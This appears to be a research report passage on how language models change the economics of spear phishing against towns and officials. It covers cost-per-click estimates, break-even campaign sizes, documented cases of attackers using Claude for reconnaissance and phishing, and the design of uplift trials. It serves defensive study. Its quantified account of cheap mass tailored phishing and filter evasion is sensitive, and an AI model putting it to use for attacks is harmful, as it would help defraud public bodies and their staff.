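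Towns might pay for such services with money from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress set up in 2021. States must pass at least 80% of their grants on to local services. The rules on what the money can buy have shifted. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reported in July that recipients may buy individual services through a membership organisation but may not pay membership fees that bundle services. An undated announcement, the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says grants can now cover membership. The center runs MS-ISAC, so it has an interest in reading the rules broadly, though the announcement may also reflect a later rule change.

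The programme's future is undecided. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes a request for $300 million a year and bills to extend the programme to 2033. Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026) reports that restoring the programme was the state technology chiefs' first priority for Congress in September. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for it in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

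### Higher susceptibility or weaker recovery

A lack of staff mostly affects what happens after someone clicks a phishing link, so it doesn't follow that language models give attackers the most uplift against the weakest organisations.

Suppose a well-staffed city and an understaffed one each receive 1,000 messages, and that in both, 4% of recipients click on a generic message and 10% on a tailored one. The well-staffed city catches most intrusions early, so one click in 20 leads to damage. In the understaffed city, eight clicks in 20 do.

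| | Harmful incidents, generic | Harmful incidents, tailored | Relative uplift | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed city | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Understaffed city | 16 | 40 | 2.5 | 24 |

The relative uplift is the same in both cities, and so is the absolute uplift in clicks, so a trial that measured only clicks would find no difference between them. But the tailored email causes eight times as many extra incidents in the understaffed city. That city is also worse off under generic phishing than the other city is under tailored phishing, so hiring someone to respond to incidents could protect it more than any restriction on models would.

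Understaffing can change the uplift itself if it affects generic and tailored emails differently. Untrained staff may be more likely to fall for a crude generic email, which raises the baseline and leaves less for tailoring to add. Losing access to shared warning services probably has a similar effect. When a thousand towns get the same email, one report can protect the other 999, but a warning about an email with a drawing of one town's footbridge is of little use to other towns. A town that lost these warnings would suffer more successful attacks of both kinds, but successful generic attacks would increase more, so the relative uplift from using a model would fall even as the town became less safe.

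## What automation does to the cost and scale of attacks

A model can help an attacker even if it writes worse messages than a person, because it can make tailored messages cheap enough to send to everyone. The Braunschweig expert did better per email than the automated system, but wrote only 100 emails.

Long before ChatGPT, security researchers had explained why spear phishing was rare. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker who targets victims individually reaches far fewer people, and can make up for that only by choosing victims worth much more than average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. But learning the names of a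 million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

The Braunschweig expert spent five minutes researching each person. At that rate, researching a million people would take 83,000 hours. The automated system could research all of them and write the emails for about $30,000.

### The price of a click

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and put the rent of a graphics processor for 50 hours at about $100. That produced 4,010 emails, at three cents and 45 seconds each. The expert needed seven minutes per email, which costs $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Dividing the cost of a message by its click rate gives the cost of a click:

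- expert: $3.50 / 0.242 = about $14
- automated: $0.03 / 0.104 = about $0.29

The expert's click costs 50 times as much, but that ratio rises and falls with the assumed wage.

| Hourly wage | Expert's cost per message | Expert's cost per click | Ratio to an automated click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.25 | $0.26 | $1.08 | 4 |
| $10 | $1.17 | $4.81 | 17 |
| $30 | $3.50 | $14.44 | 50 |
| $60 | $7.00 | $28.88 | 100 |

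Few people with the expert's skill work for $2.25 an hour. Hazell counts the lower skill requirement as a separate advantage, since a model lets less capable attackers send convincing emails they could not have written themselves.

The price of the model hardly matters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the writing alone at 0.2 to 0.4 cents with commercial models, and Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents for research and writing. Human checking costs far more. Heiding and colleagues took about a minute to check an email that needed no changes, which at $30 an hour is 50 cents, or 17 times the cost of producing an email with the Braunschweig system. An attacker who cares about cost would skip the check and accept some emails with factual errors.

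Generic phishing is still cheaper per click. Suppose that sending any message costs one cent, a figure Heiding and colleagues use. Among the Braunschweig employees with public information, a click then costs about 17 cents with generic messages and about 39 cents with automated tailored ones. An attacker who has unlimited addresses and doesn't care who clicks has little reason to tailor messages. But an attacker trying to get into a particular council has a fixed list of addresses, and tailoring 100 messages brings 4.5 more clicks for an extra $3, or about 67 cents per extra click.

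### Where "50 times more profitable" comes from

Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, the figure that Microsoft repeated. In their model, an email's expected profit is

chance of a click × chance that a click brings in money × payoff − cost of the attacker's time − other costs

The analysis uses click rates from the researchers' own trial and a payoff of $136 per successful attack, based on industry estimates. The researchers found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from lawful marketing of 0.6% (real estate), 2.35% (the median) and 7.9% (food and drink). An expert email takes 30 minutes and an automated one takes one minute. The attacker's time costs either $34.55 an hour, the average American wage, or $2.25 an hour, a global average.

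At the median conversion rate, an automated email brings in $1.72 on average, compared with $1.73 for an expert's email, but the attacker can send 60 automated emails in an hour and only two by hand.

| Conversion rate | Expert, $2.25 wage | Automated, $2.25 wage | Expert, US wage | Automated, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | −$33.70 | −$11.20 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | −$31.10 | $65.70 |
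| 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | −$22.90 | $309.60 |

These are hourly profits after subtracting the wage. A ratio makes sense only where both methods make money. In the two cases where they do, automation is 82 and 36 times as profitable. Neither ratio is 50, and the closest match is in the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which used a Russian wage of $5.47. At the highest conversion rate, it gives hourly profits of $338.60 with automation and $6.10 without, a ratio of 55. Changing only the wage moved the ratio from 55 to 36.

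Most of the advantage comes from the assumed times. If the payoff were very large, the ratio would be about 30, because 30 minutes is 30 times one minute. But Heiding and colleagues also say that full automation removes all manual work, so the one-minute figure is somewhat arbitrary. Assuming half a minute instead would roughly double the hourly profit.

A bigger problem is that the model combines the cost of individual emails with the click rate of a group email. It assumes the expert spends half an hour per recipient, which is a fair estimate for researching and writing to one person, since the researchers took an average of 34 minutes each for four people. But the trial's 24 expert emails shared one text. If writing it took half an hour, that is 75 seconds per recipient, and the expert's profit at the median conversion rate and the low wage rises from about $1 an hour to about $80, not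 far below the $98 from automation.

It also counts 15 minutes for every copy of the control group's spam. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a preprint about the earlier gift-card trial, treated the cost of sending one generic email to all 112 recipients as negligible, which is much closer to how spam works.

### How large a campaign has to be

Automation also has a start-up cost, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120 (260 hours of programming at $62 an hour). They calculate how many people an attacker paid $2.25 an hour must target to earn that back. The result depends on the volunteers' click rate of 54%, so the last column below shows the result using the 10.4% measured at Braunschweig.

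| Conversion rate | Targets needed at 54% clicks | Targets needed at 10.4% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | never breaks even |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 66,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 15,700 |

Heiding and colleagues say that automation becomes more profitable than expert spear phishing at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. With their published inputs, the crossover is near 15,500. At 5,000 targets and the median conversion rate, the expert would make about $3,000, while the automated campaign would still be about $8,000 short of paying for its tool. The higher wage in the preprint gives a crossover of about 6,200, so the claim may be left over from that version. However, one person would need almost four years of full-time work to write 15,500 emails by hand, and the model doesn't include this limit.

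The start-up cost has probably fallen since. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of discussions on cybercrime forums, found that coding assistants mostly save time for people who can already program. If a tool cost a tenth as much, an attacker would need only a tenth as many targets to recover the cost.

### One parliament or forty thousand towns

Writing to all 650 members of a parliament by hand, at seven minutes each, takes about 76 hours, which is two weeks' work for one person and costs $2,275 at $30 an hour. Automation would cut the cost to about $20, but the saving would matter little to a foreign intelligence service. If the members clicked at the Braunschweig rates, the automated messages would also get about 90 fewer clicks than those written by hand.

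Heiding and colleagues leave espionage out of their model because its payoff is political. They say full automation may be the wrong choice for a single, carefully aimed attack, such as the one in 2016 on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They still expect automation to save spies time and help them reach more targets. An intelligence service could also write to every member's aides, relatives and party colleagues. Ten such people per member would mean another 6,500 emails, or 19 weeks of work by hand. A state can afford that too, but it may not have enough people who write the language well.

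Local government is a much larger target. *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counts 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025. Of these, 38,704 are counties, municipalities and townships. The rest are independent school districts and special districts, which run services such as fire protection and libraries.

| One email to each of 38,704 local governments | By hand | Automated |
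|---|---|---|
| Time | 4,515 hours of work | 484 hours on one processor |
| Cost of writing | about $135,000 | about $1,160 |
| Clicks at Braunschweig rates | about 9,400 | about 4,000 |
| Income at $136 and 2.35% | about $30,000 | about $13,000 |

A criminal who wrote these emails by hand would lose about $105,000. One who already had the tool would make more than $11,000, despite getting fewer than half as many clicks. This is the clearest case that a model can provide uplift even when it writes worse than an expert.

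*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes the same problem for attacks on software. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less, so attackers have tended to leave small programs alone. Likewise, an attacker needs about as long to read the minutes of Ruth Alder's council as those of a large city, which has more money to steal.

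The $136 payoff is the weakest part of this calculation for public bodies, because Heiding and colleagues chose it to reflect ordinary consumer fraud. They say that targeted corporate fraud can bring in over $10,000. A single theft as large as the €236,000 that Alkmaar lost would pay for the whole automated campaign, including the tool, more than ten times over. But larger payoffs also help attackers who write emails by hand. At the median conversion rate, their emails to clerks would be profitable if the average theft exceeded about $600.

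Attackers struggle to know in advance which towns will pay. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, an attacker who works on victims one at a time needs to be able to see their value beforehand. A minister's value is obvious, but nothing on a town's website shows that its clerk would transfer a large sum after one email. At three cents a message, a criminal can find out which clerks would by emailing all of them.

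### What still limits scale

Sending 38,704 emails would take about 390 web domains, because filters tend to flag a domain after about 100 emails, according to the marketing advice that Heiding and colleagues cite. The domains would cost only about $390 at $1 each, but their model includes no cost for managing them. Its click rate also comes from volunteers who received emails that had already got past the filters.

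Some recipients will also write back. Alder might ask which drawing has changed before she opens anything. If 2% of the clerks replied, the attacker would have about 770 conversations to keep up. A model could write the answers, but the trials measured clicks and passwords, so they don't show how well a model can deceive someone who asks questions.

Turning access into money is probably the hardest step to automate. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense once one counts the work of choosing victims and getting money out of them. Heiding and colleagues leave out the time between a click and a payment, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. If that work took two hours per successful theft, then at the median conversion rate and the low wage, the automated attacker's profit would fall from $98 to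 about $38 an hour, while the expert's would fall by less than 20 cents. The automated attacker loses more because faster writing makes the remaining work a larger share of the total time.

Criminals' conversations suggest that AI has changed this later work very little. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed 373,024 posts and comments from fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum. They found 1,102 that mentioned AI, of which 682 were in the hacking community. The communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money had eight between them, compared with about 52 if they had mentioned AI at the forum's average rate. Mentions are an imperfect measure of use, though, because a money launderer could translate messages with a chatbot without posting about it.

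Sundriyal and colleagues also found that 72% of users took part in only one stage of the fraud business, and that people who forge documents, attack banks and launder money overlap less than chance would predict. An attacker with 4,000 clicks from town halls may therefore have to find other people to use them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* argues that organisation and administration matter more to large-scale cybercrime than programming does, and that much of the business already runs on ready-made scripts.

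Heiding and colleagues warn that the high profits may last only until people and companies adapt. If every clerk got a tailored email each week, clerks would soon stop trusting an email because it mentioned the footbridge.

Defenders stop much mass phishing by recognising text they have seen before. Automation weakens this defence because a model can word every message differently. Attackers still reuse other details, such as sender names. The Braunschweig system used only 12 invented senders for thousands of emails, and Czybik and colleagues say that a filter could have caught the campaign by those names. A town hall that received two or three of the emails would be unlikely to notice the repetition, but a provider that handles email for hundreds of towns could see it easily.

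## What incident reports show about AI in attacks on officials

Cheap automated research gives attackers a reason to use language models against officials. Incident reports can show whether they do, but the evidence that a model was involved varies widely. A model's developer can see its use in a customer's account logs. An investigator who has only the message may infer it from the wording or the code. In other cases, people assume a model was used because the message was fluent or because they think attackers now use AI for everything.

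### Operations in a developer's logs

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers asked its model, Claude, to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation against government, military and diplomatic staff, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used AI to gather public information, build lists of people to phish, register web domains, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. They stepped in mainly to adjust its instructions.

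In one part of the operation, the operators abused a legitimate sign-in procedure to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of diplomatic and government personnel. They took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. This is strong evidence that attackers have automated the phishing of officials and that some of it worked. Anthropic does not describe the wording of the emails or say whether each was tailored to its recipient. The documented help was mostly with tasks other than writing the message, while the trials measured the effect of the message itself.

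The same operators took over WhatsApp accounts by linking their own devices to them. They blocked read receipts so that victims would not notice, and exported conversations in bulk. The targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations that the operators targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live attacks. Eight successes out of 20 would be a rate of 40% per organisation, but the rate per recipient can't be calculated because the number of people who received a phishing email is unknown. It would be 40% if one person at each organisation received an email, but only about 0.5% if 100 people at each did and they acted independently.

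Anthropic has described three other operations that reached governments or political organisations. One, GTG-1002, was a China-linked campaign disclosed in November 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that it compromised government targets in several countries. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) says the attackers breached a small number of organisations in all.

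| Operation | What the model did | Main ways in | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Built target lists, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Phishing, hotel Wi-Fi, stolen credentials | Mail from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-1002, China-linked espionage | Carried out much of the intrusion by itself | Flaw in a public web server | Small number of breaches, including governments |
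| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Looked for software flaws, scanned foreign government systems | Software flaws, weak or stolen passwords | Citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-50029, lone French-speaking activist | Wrote break-in tools and a search engine for stolen data | Flaws in websites | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, among them European political parties |

Phishing was a main way of gaining access only in the first operation. The other three are evidence that AI helps people attack public and political bodies, but they are weak evidence about phishing.

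None of the public bodies in these cases is identified as a town hall. Anthropic argues that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable", which matches the economics of writing to 38,704 local governments, but its published cases do not yet show this happening. They may leave out such attacks even if they occur, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and an invoice fraud against Ruth Alder would be neither.

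Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the account holders used the model to develop malware. Phishing decreased by 8.6% from the first half of the period to the second. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, interprets this decrease as a sign that attackers have moved on to more operationally significant uses.

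That is possible, but the way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts allows other explanations. They included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Malware is easier for a developer to detect than a request for a polite email about a footbridge drawing, which looks like ordinary office work. Attackers may also have moved their writing to other models. Mishcon de Reya warns that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The Braunschweig researchers ran their whole system on their own hardware, so a criminal who copied them would not appear in any developer's logs.

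Anthropic (2025) expected the cases in an earlier threat report to reflect wider patterns. This seems reasonable for attackers' aims and methods, but much less so for proportions, such as the share of attackers who use AI for phishing.

### Cloned voices of senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal and state officials, or their contacts. Some received a malicious link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging platform.

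A second warning followed in December. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates the activity back to at least 2023 and adds members of Congress, the White House and the Cabinet to those impersonated. The impostors usually started with a text message and almost immediately asked to switch to an encrypted app such as Signal. There they might discuss trade policy, propose a meeting with the president, or ask for a passport copy, a wire transfer or an authentication code.

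The FBI says the voices were AI-generated but does not explain how it knows. It may well have recordings or a provider's records, so its statement deserves more weight than a journalist's guess. But outsiders can't check it, and the FBI also says that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to a real one.

Even if every voice was artificial, the warnings provide little evidence about language models, because cloning a voice takes different technology from researching a person and writing to them. The FBI's example of an opening text is a short request to schedule a Signal call, which anyone could write in a few seconds.

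The warnings also do not include the number of targets or victims. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reports that the FBI did not immediately respond when asked how many people had received the messages. The change in the start date from April 2025 to 2023 is a reason for caution about trends, because a plot of incidents by the date of the first warning would show a threat that was at least two years old as new in 2025.

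*Threat intelligence report* (Herlevi and Gellin, 2025) found that voice and video deepfakes made up only a fraction of the attacks that got past filters and reached employees in ordinary offices. The data come from customers of the training company Hoxhunt, so they would largely miss messages sent to a senator's personal phone.

### A campaign with no sign of AI

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a phishing campaign by a China-aligned group that the security firm calls TA419, which tried to get into the accounts of US experts on AI policy. The attackers apparently did not use AI, although every newspaper headline about the campaign in October 2026 mentioned it and the report's title is a pun on the errors that language models make.

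*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group posed in July as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Its emails invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. In February it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted feedback on the military use of Claude. The group sent a malicious link only to people who replied. The link led to a fake sign-in page that could capture a login even when the victim used two-factor authentication.

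Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports fewer than ten targets. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who thought the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" and asked others in the field about it. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, says Proofpoint did not say whether the attackers got into any accounts. Neither Reuters nor Otto reports that the attackers used an AI model.

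AI use has not been shown, though the attackers could have drafted the emails with a language model without anyone knowing. They had little need for one, since ten emails would take 70 minutes at the seven minutes per person that the Braunschweig expert took. The hard part was knowing that these ten people would want to hear from Lynne Parker, and a spy who follows AI policy would already know that.

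The same method had appeared a year earlier. *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks* (Hipolito, 2025) describes another Chinese group, TA415, that posed as a senior congressional figure and as the US-China Business Council to reach government, academic and think tank staff.

Attacks that succeed without a language model are evidence of how well phishing works without one. The 2016 attack on John Podesta, for example, succeeded six years before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has reported whether any of TA419's attacks succeeded, so they can't be counted as successes.

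One attacker may appear on both sides of the comparison. Anthropic's identification of GTG-20006 fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group also known as APT29. Enterprise Security Tech reports that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab suspected the same group in an email campaign that imitated the structure of real State Department addresses. The researchers were struck by how well the attackers knew the US government's internal processes. That knowledge is not evidence that they used a language model, since intelligence services have many ways to get it. Counts of the emails and break-ins in both campaigns might allow a rough before-and-after comparison for a single attacker, but no such counts are public.

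### Estimates of the AI-written share

How much phishing do models write? Published answers range from under 5% to over 80%.

*Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) gives figures from Hoxhunt, which collects suspicious emails that its customers' employees report. In each of the first eleven months of 2025, under 5% of attacks seemed to be AI-generated. In samples, the share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January.

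Hoxhunt's analysts looked for traces of AI in the email and on the page behind the link. These included tidy labels such as "Main Content" in the code, boxes with rounded corners, emojis next to the requested action, and polished, formal language. Each trace can appear even if the attacker did not use AI. For example, a criminal who copies a bank's real email also copies the traces of any model the bank used to design it. The method also misses some uses of AI. A plain three-line message written by a model has no boxes or labels, and Baker and Cartier say their analysis does not capture uses such as reconnaissance.

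The jump in December is hard to interpret. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports it alongside an analysis of more than 50 million attacks and simulations, but the AI shares come from monthly samples. Baker and Cartier do not give the sizes of those samples, saying only that November's was smaller than the other two. They also write that the trend has held steady into 2026, although the share fell by more than a quarter in January.

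Counts from APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, offer a rough check on Hoxhunt's figures. APWG recorded 14,980 distinct phishing email campaigns in November 2025 and 14,091 in December. If Hoxhunt's shares applied to these campaigns, the number written by AI would have risen from about 600 to 7,900 in one month, while the rest fell from about 14,400 to 6,200. It seems more likely that a few popular phishing kits adopted templates in the style Hoxhunt's analysts look for than that thousands of criminals switched tools in a month. APWG tells campaigns apart by subject line, while Hoxhunt counts reported emails, so a few very large mailings could also have raised Hoxhunt's AI share without adding many campaigns to APWG's count.

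Other security vendors circulate figures over 80%. These need not contradict Hoxhunt's, because "AI-generated" can mean different things. Suppose criminals sent 1,000 phishing emails. They used AI somewhere in the work behind 800 of them, perhaps to translate a sentence or code a web page. A model wrote the text of 300, and 40 of those have visible traces of AI in their code. An analyst could truthfully report the AI-generated share as 80%, 30% or 4%, depending on the definition.

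Detectors add their own errors. If models write 5% of phishing emails, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the emails that people wrote, it will flag 23.5% of all phishing emails as AI-written, and most of those will be false alarms. A vendor can measure the false alarm rate only on emails known to be written by people, such as phishing from before ChatGPT, and criminals' style has changed since then for reasons other than AI.

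Some claims that attackers used AI are made without any attempt to detect it. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* summarises research by the security firm Cofense, which found that 76% of the links that began an infection appeared only once among its customers. The article credits AI-driven tools with this variety, but a simple script can give every recipient a different link, and spammers had such scripts long before language models. The same research found that 94% of those one-off links led to infrastructure already seen in other attacks, which an email provider serving many towns could look for.

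The Hoxhunt report's most relevant finding for officials is that the new mass campaigns, according to Baker and Cartier, are not individualised spear phishing. They describe automatic personalisation as fairly common but poor, and some emails arrived with the placeholder for the victim's details still in the text. By this account, most of the AI phishing that reaches employees resembles the mailbox warning more than the footbridge email.

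The account may be too reassuring, because Hoxhunt sees only the emails that employees report. In the study by Weinz and colleagues, staff at the larger companies were less likely to report an unthreatening email, so well-crafted spear phishing is the most likely to be missing from Hoxhunt's data. Hoxhunt's commercial interest could explain why it publicised a surge, but not why it reported figures under 5% for most of a year.

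### Why incidents cannot give an uplift

Calculating relative uplift requires four numbers: attempts and successes with a model, and attempts and successes without one. Incident reports usually include only a partial count of successes with a model. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Its view that these operations would until recently have needed many skilled people is informed and probably right, but it is an expert's estimate of what attackers could have done without AI, not a measurement.

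The missing attempts matter more than one might expect. Let *s* be the share of successful attacks that used AI and *a* the share of all attempts that did. Then

relative uplift = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

If investigators found that attackers had used AI in half of all successful phishing attacks on town halls, the implications would depend entirely on *a*.

| AI share of attempts | Implied relative uplift |
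|---|---|
| 4% (Hoxhunt, November 2025) | 24 |
| 40% (Hoxhunt, January 2026) | 1.5 |
| 56% (Hoxhunt, December 2025) | 0.8 |
| 80% (other vendors) | 0.25 |

Depending on what share of all attempts used AI, the same break-ins could mean that AI makes an attempt 24 times as likely to succeed, or only a quarter as likely. Until that share is measured much better, more confirmed incidents will not show whether AI raises or lowers the success rate.

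Even a proper count of attempts would not show how much AI helped the attacker. The activist in GTG-50029 breached at least 14 of 42 targets, a rare case with figures for both breaches and targets. But nobody knows how many of the 42 the same person would have breached without Claude. Comparing that person with activists who don't use AI would not help much, since people who build their own attack tools probably differ from other activists in skill and persistence.

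Selective disclosure also skews the incident record. Developers publish striking cases and can see only how their own models are used. Security firms see only attacks on their customers, so they miss attacks on towns that can't afford their services. Victims often don't report attacks unless the law requires it. Failed attacks are the least likely to be recorded, because a clerk who deletes a strange email rarely tells anyone.

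The incidents establish that attackers have adopted language models, and they provide some facts about targets and methods that the trials could not have produced. At least one state espionage group has used a commercial model to run phishing against diplomats and government staff. Attackers also target former officials, relatives and policy experts, who may have no security department to protect them.

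The attackers' methods differ from those in the trials. The Braunschweig and Texas trials measured whether a single email got a click. TA419's first emails had no malicious link, so a trial of that design would have counted them as failures. The people posing as senior US officials wanted a conversation on Signal. One spy can manage ten such conversations by hand, but would need many colleagues, or perhaps a language model, to keep up several hundred at once.

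## How uplift should be measured

Discussions of AI phishing mix up three questions: whether model-written messages beat human ones, whether tailored messages beat generic ones, and whether an attacker does better with a model than without one.

Only the last question matches what evaluators of other dangerous capabilities mean by uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, measures what non-experts gain from an unreleased model over what they can do with internet access. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this general kind, none of which concerns phishing. Eight concern weapons or dangerous pathogens, and the ninth is a hacking challenge that Meta gave to 62 internal volunteers. A brief search in December 2026 found no phishing trial that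 randomly assigned would-be attackers to work with or without a model.

The two volunteer trials by Heiding and colleagues come closest to measuring uplift, because the same researchers wrote emails by hand and with a model's help. But the researchers were specialists and sent each group a different kind of email, so the results provide little evidence of what a novice would gain.

The uplift for attackers depends on what they would do without a model, so the two comparisons of messages are not enough to calculate it. Suppose that without a model, 70 of every 100 would-be attackers send a generic message with a click rate of 4%, 20 write a clumsy tailored message with a click rate of 8%, and ten give up. Counting those who give up as zero, the average click rate is 4.4%. If all 100 achieve a click rate of 10% with a model, the relative uplift is 2.3. Comparing the model's message with the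 generic one would give 2.5, and with the clumsy one, 1.25.

### A trial for town halls

A trial could answer all three questions if enough small municipalities agreed to a simulated phishing exercise. Researchers would need to randomly assign each would-be attacker their tools and, in a separate draw, a town hall.

A phishing trial would need stand-ins for the attackers, because real criminals would not take part. Recruiting them takes work. The weapons study invited over 7,000 people and registered more than 2,000, but ended up with 527 usable teams. It also tried to balance experience with language models across its groups. This matters because a complete novice may gain little from a model at first but much more after six months of practice, as an expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues. The trial should therefore record each participant's experience and give everyone the same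 short lesson.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) adds a group of human experts. A phishing study also needs a generic phishing message for comparison.

| Group | Tools | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | Web search and ordinary software | Baseline for uplift |
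| Novice with the model | The same, plus the model | Uplift over the novice without it |
| Model alone | Automated search and writing | Shows whether the novice adds anything |
| Phishing specialist | Web search and ordinary software | Tests the model against an expert |
| Generic message by the same model | No information about recipients | Tests tailoring against mass mailing |

The human writers should work from the same public information as the model. Czybik and colleagues did this at Braunschweig. Their expert also used the same false senders as the model and had seven minutes per person. At that rate, a writer would have 84 minutes for the 12 people in Ruth Alder's town hall.

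Giving novices equal time per message would hide the model's main advantage, so the trial should also record how many messages each novice could have finished. Suppose a novice alone writes 12 emails in 84 minutes with a click rate of 5%, while a novice with the model writes 120 in the same time with a click rate of 10%. The relative uplift is 2 for clicks per message but 20 for clicks per hour.

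To isolate the effect of tailoring, the generic and tailored emails should be about the same subject, which they were not at Braunschweig. In the town halls, both versions could announce a corrected document for the next council meeting, with only the tailored one mentioning the footbridge. Using several subjects would reduce the influence of any one unusually effective email. The specialist and the model should write about the same subjects, but the novices should choose their own, because a model may help them most by suggesting a good pretext.

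The link should lead to a harmless login page that records whether someone submits a password but never stores the password itself. Field experiments measured outcomes like this long before language models existed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes one that asked for university credentials ten days after training. Of the people trained in mindfulness, 7.5% responded, compared with 13.4% of those trained in rules for spotting phishing.

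Researchers should measure outcomes across everyone they assigned to a group, not just those who opened the email. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 46 of the 243 people who saw no security warning clicked, or 19%. The paper reports 48.9% because it counts only the 94 people known to have opened the email. That made sense there, since people who never opened the email could not see whether it carried a warning. But in a trial of tailoring, the subject line is part of the treatment and may change who opens the email. Counts of opens are also unreliable because they depend on a hidden image, which more than a quarter of the no-warning group's email programs blocked.

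Studies should measure reporting as a second outcome. For a small office, the useful measure is whether anyone reports the attack before the first colleague gives away a password, and how long the report takes. A tailored email could be more dangerous than a generic one with the same click rate if staff take a day longer to report it.

### How many people and how many town halls

The number of people needed depends mostly on how small a difference the trial has to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

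n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the messages worked equally well, chance would produce a "significant" difference in one trial out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84.

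| Rates to tell apart | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 10% (clicks) | 280 | 460 |
| 5.9% and 10.4% (clicks, Braunschweig staff with public information) | 565 | 935 |
| 7% and 10% (clicks) | 1,350 | 2,240 |
| 1.8% and 4.4% (passwords) | 690 | 1,150 |

The last row uses the password rates estimated earlier from the Texas trial. Measuring passwords requires a sample about two and a half times as large as measuring clicks does, which helps explain why so many trials measure only clicks.

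Alder's town hall is too small to run this trial by itself. If six people received each kind of email, five would have to click on one kind and none on the other before chance became an unlikely explanation. Small municipalities therefore have to pool their results. Distinguishing a 4% click rate from a 10% one takes at least 24 offices of 12 people in each group, and distinguishing 7% from 10% takes at least 113.

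The complication is that colleagues resemble and warn one another, so 12 people in one office provide less information than 12 people in 12 offices. Statisticians describe the resemblance by ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between offices. With *m* people per office, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the earlier example, half of all offices have a click rate of 2% and half have 18%. The variance between offices is 0.08² and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9, so ρ is about 0.07. A sample made up of whole 12-person offices must therefore be about 1.8 times as large as a sample of independently chosen people to give the same precision.

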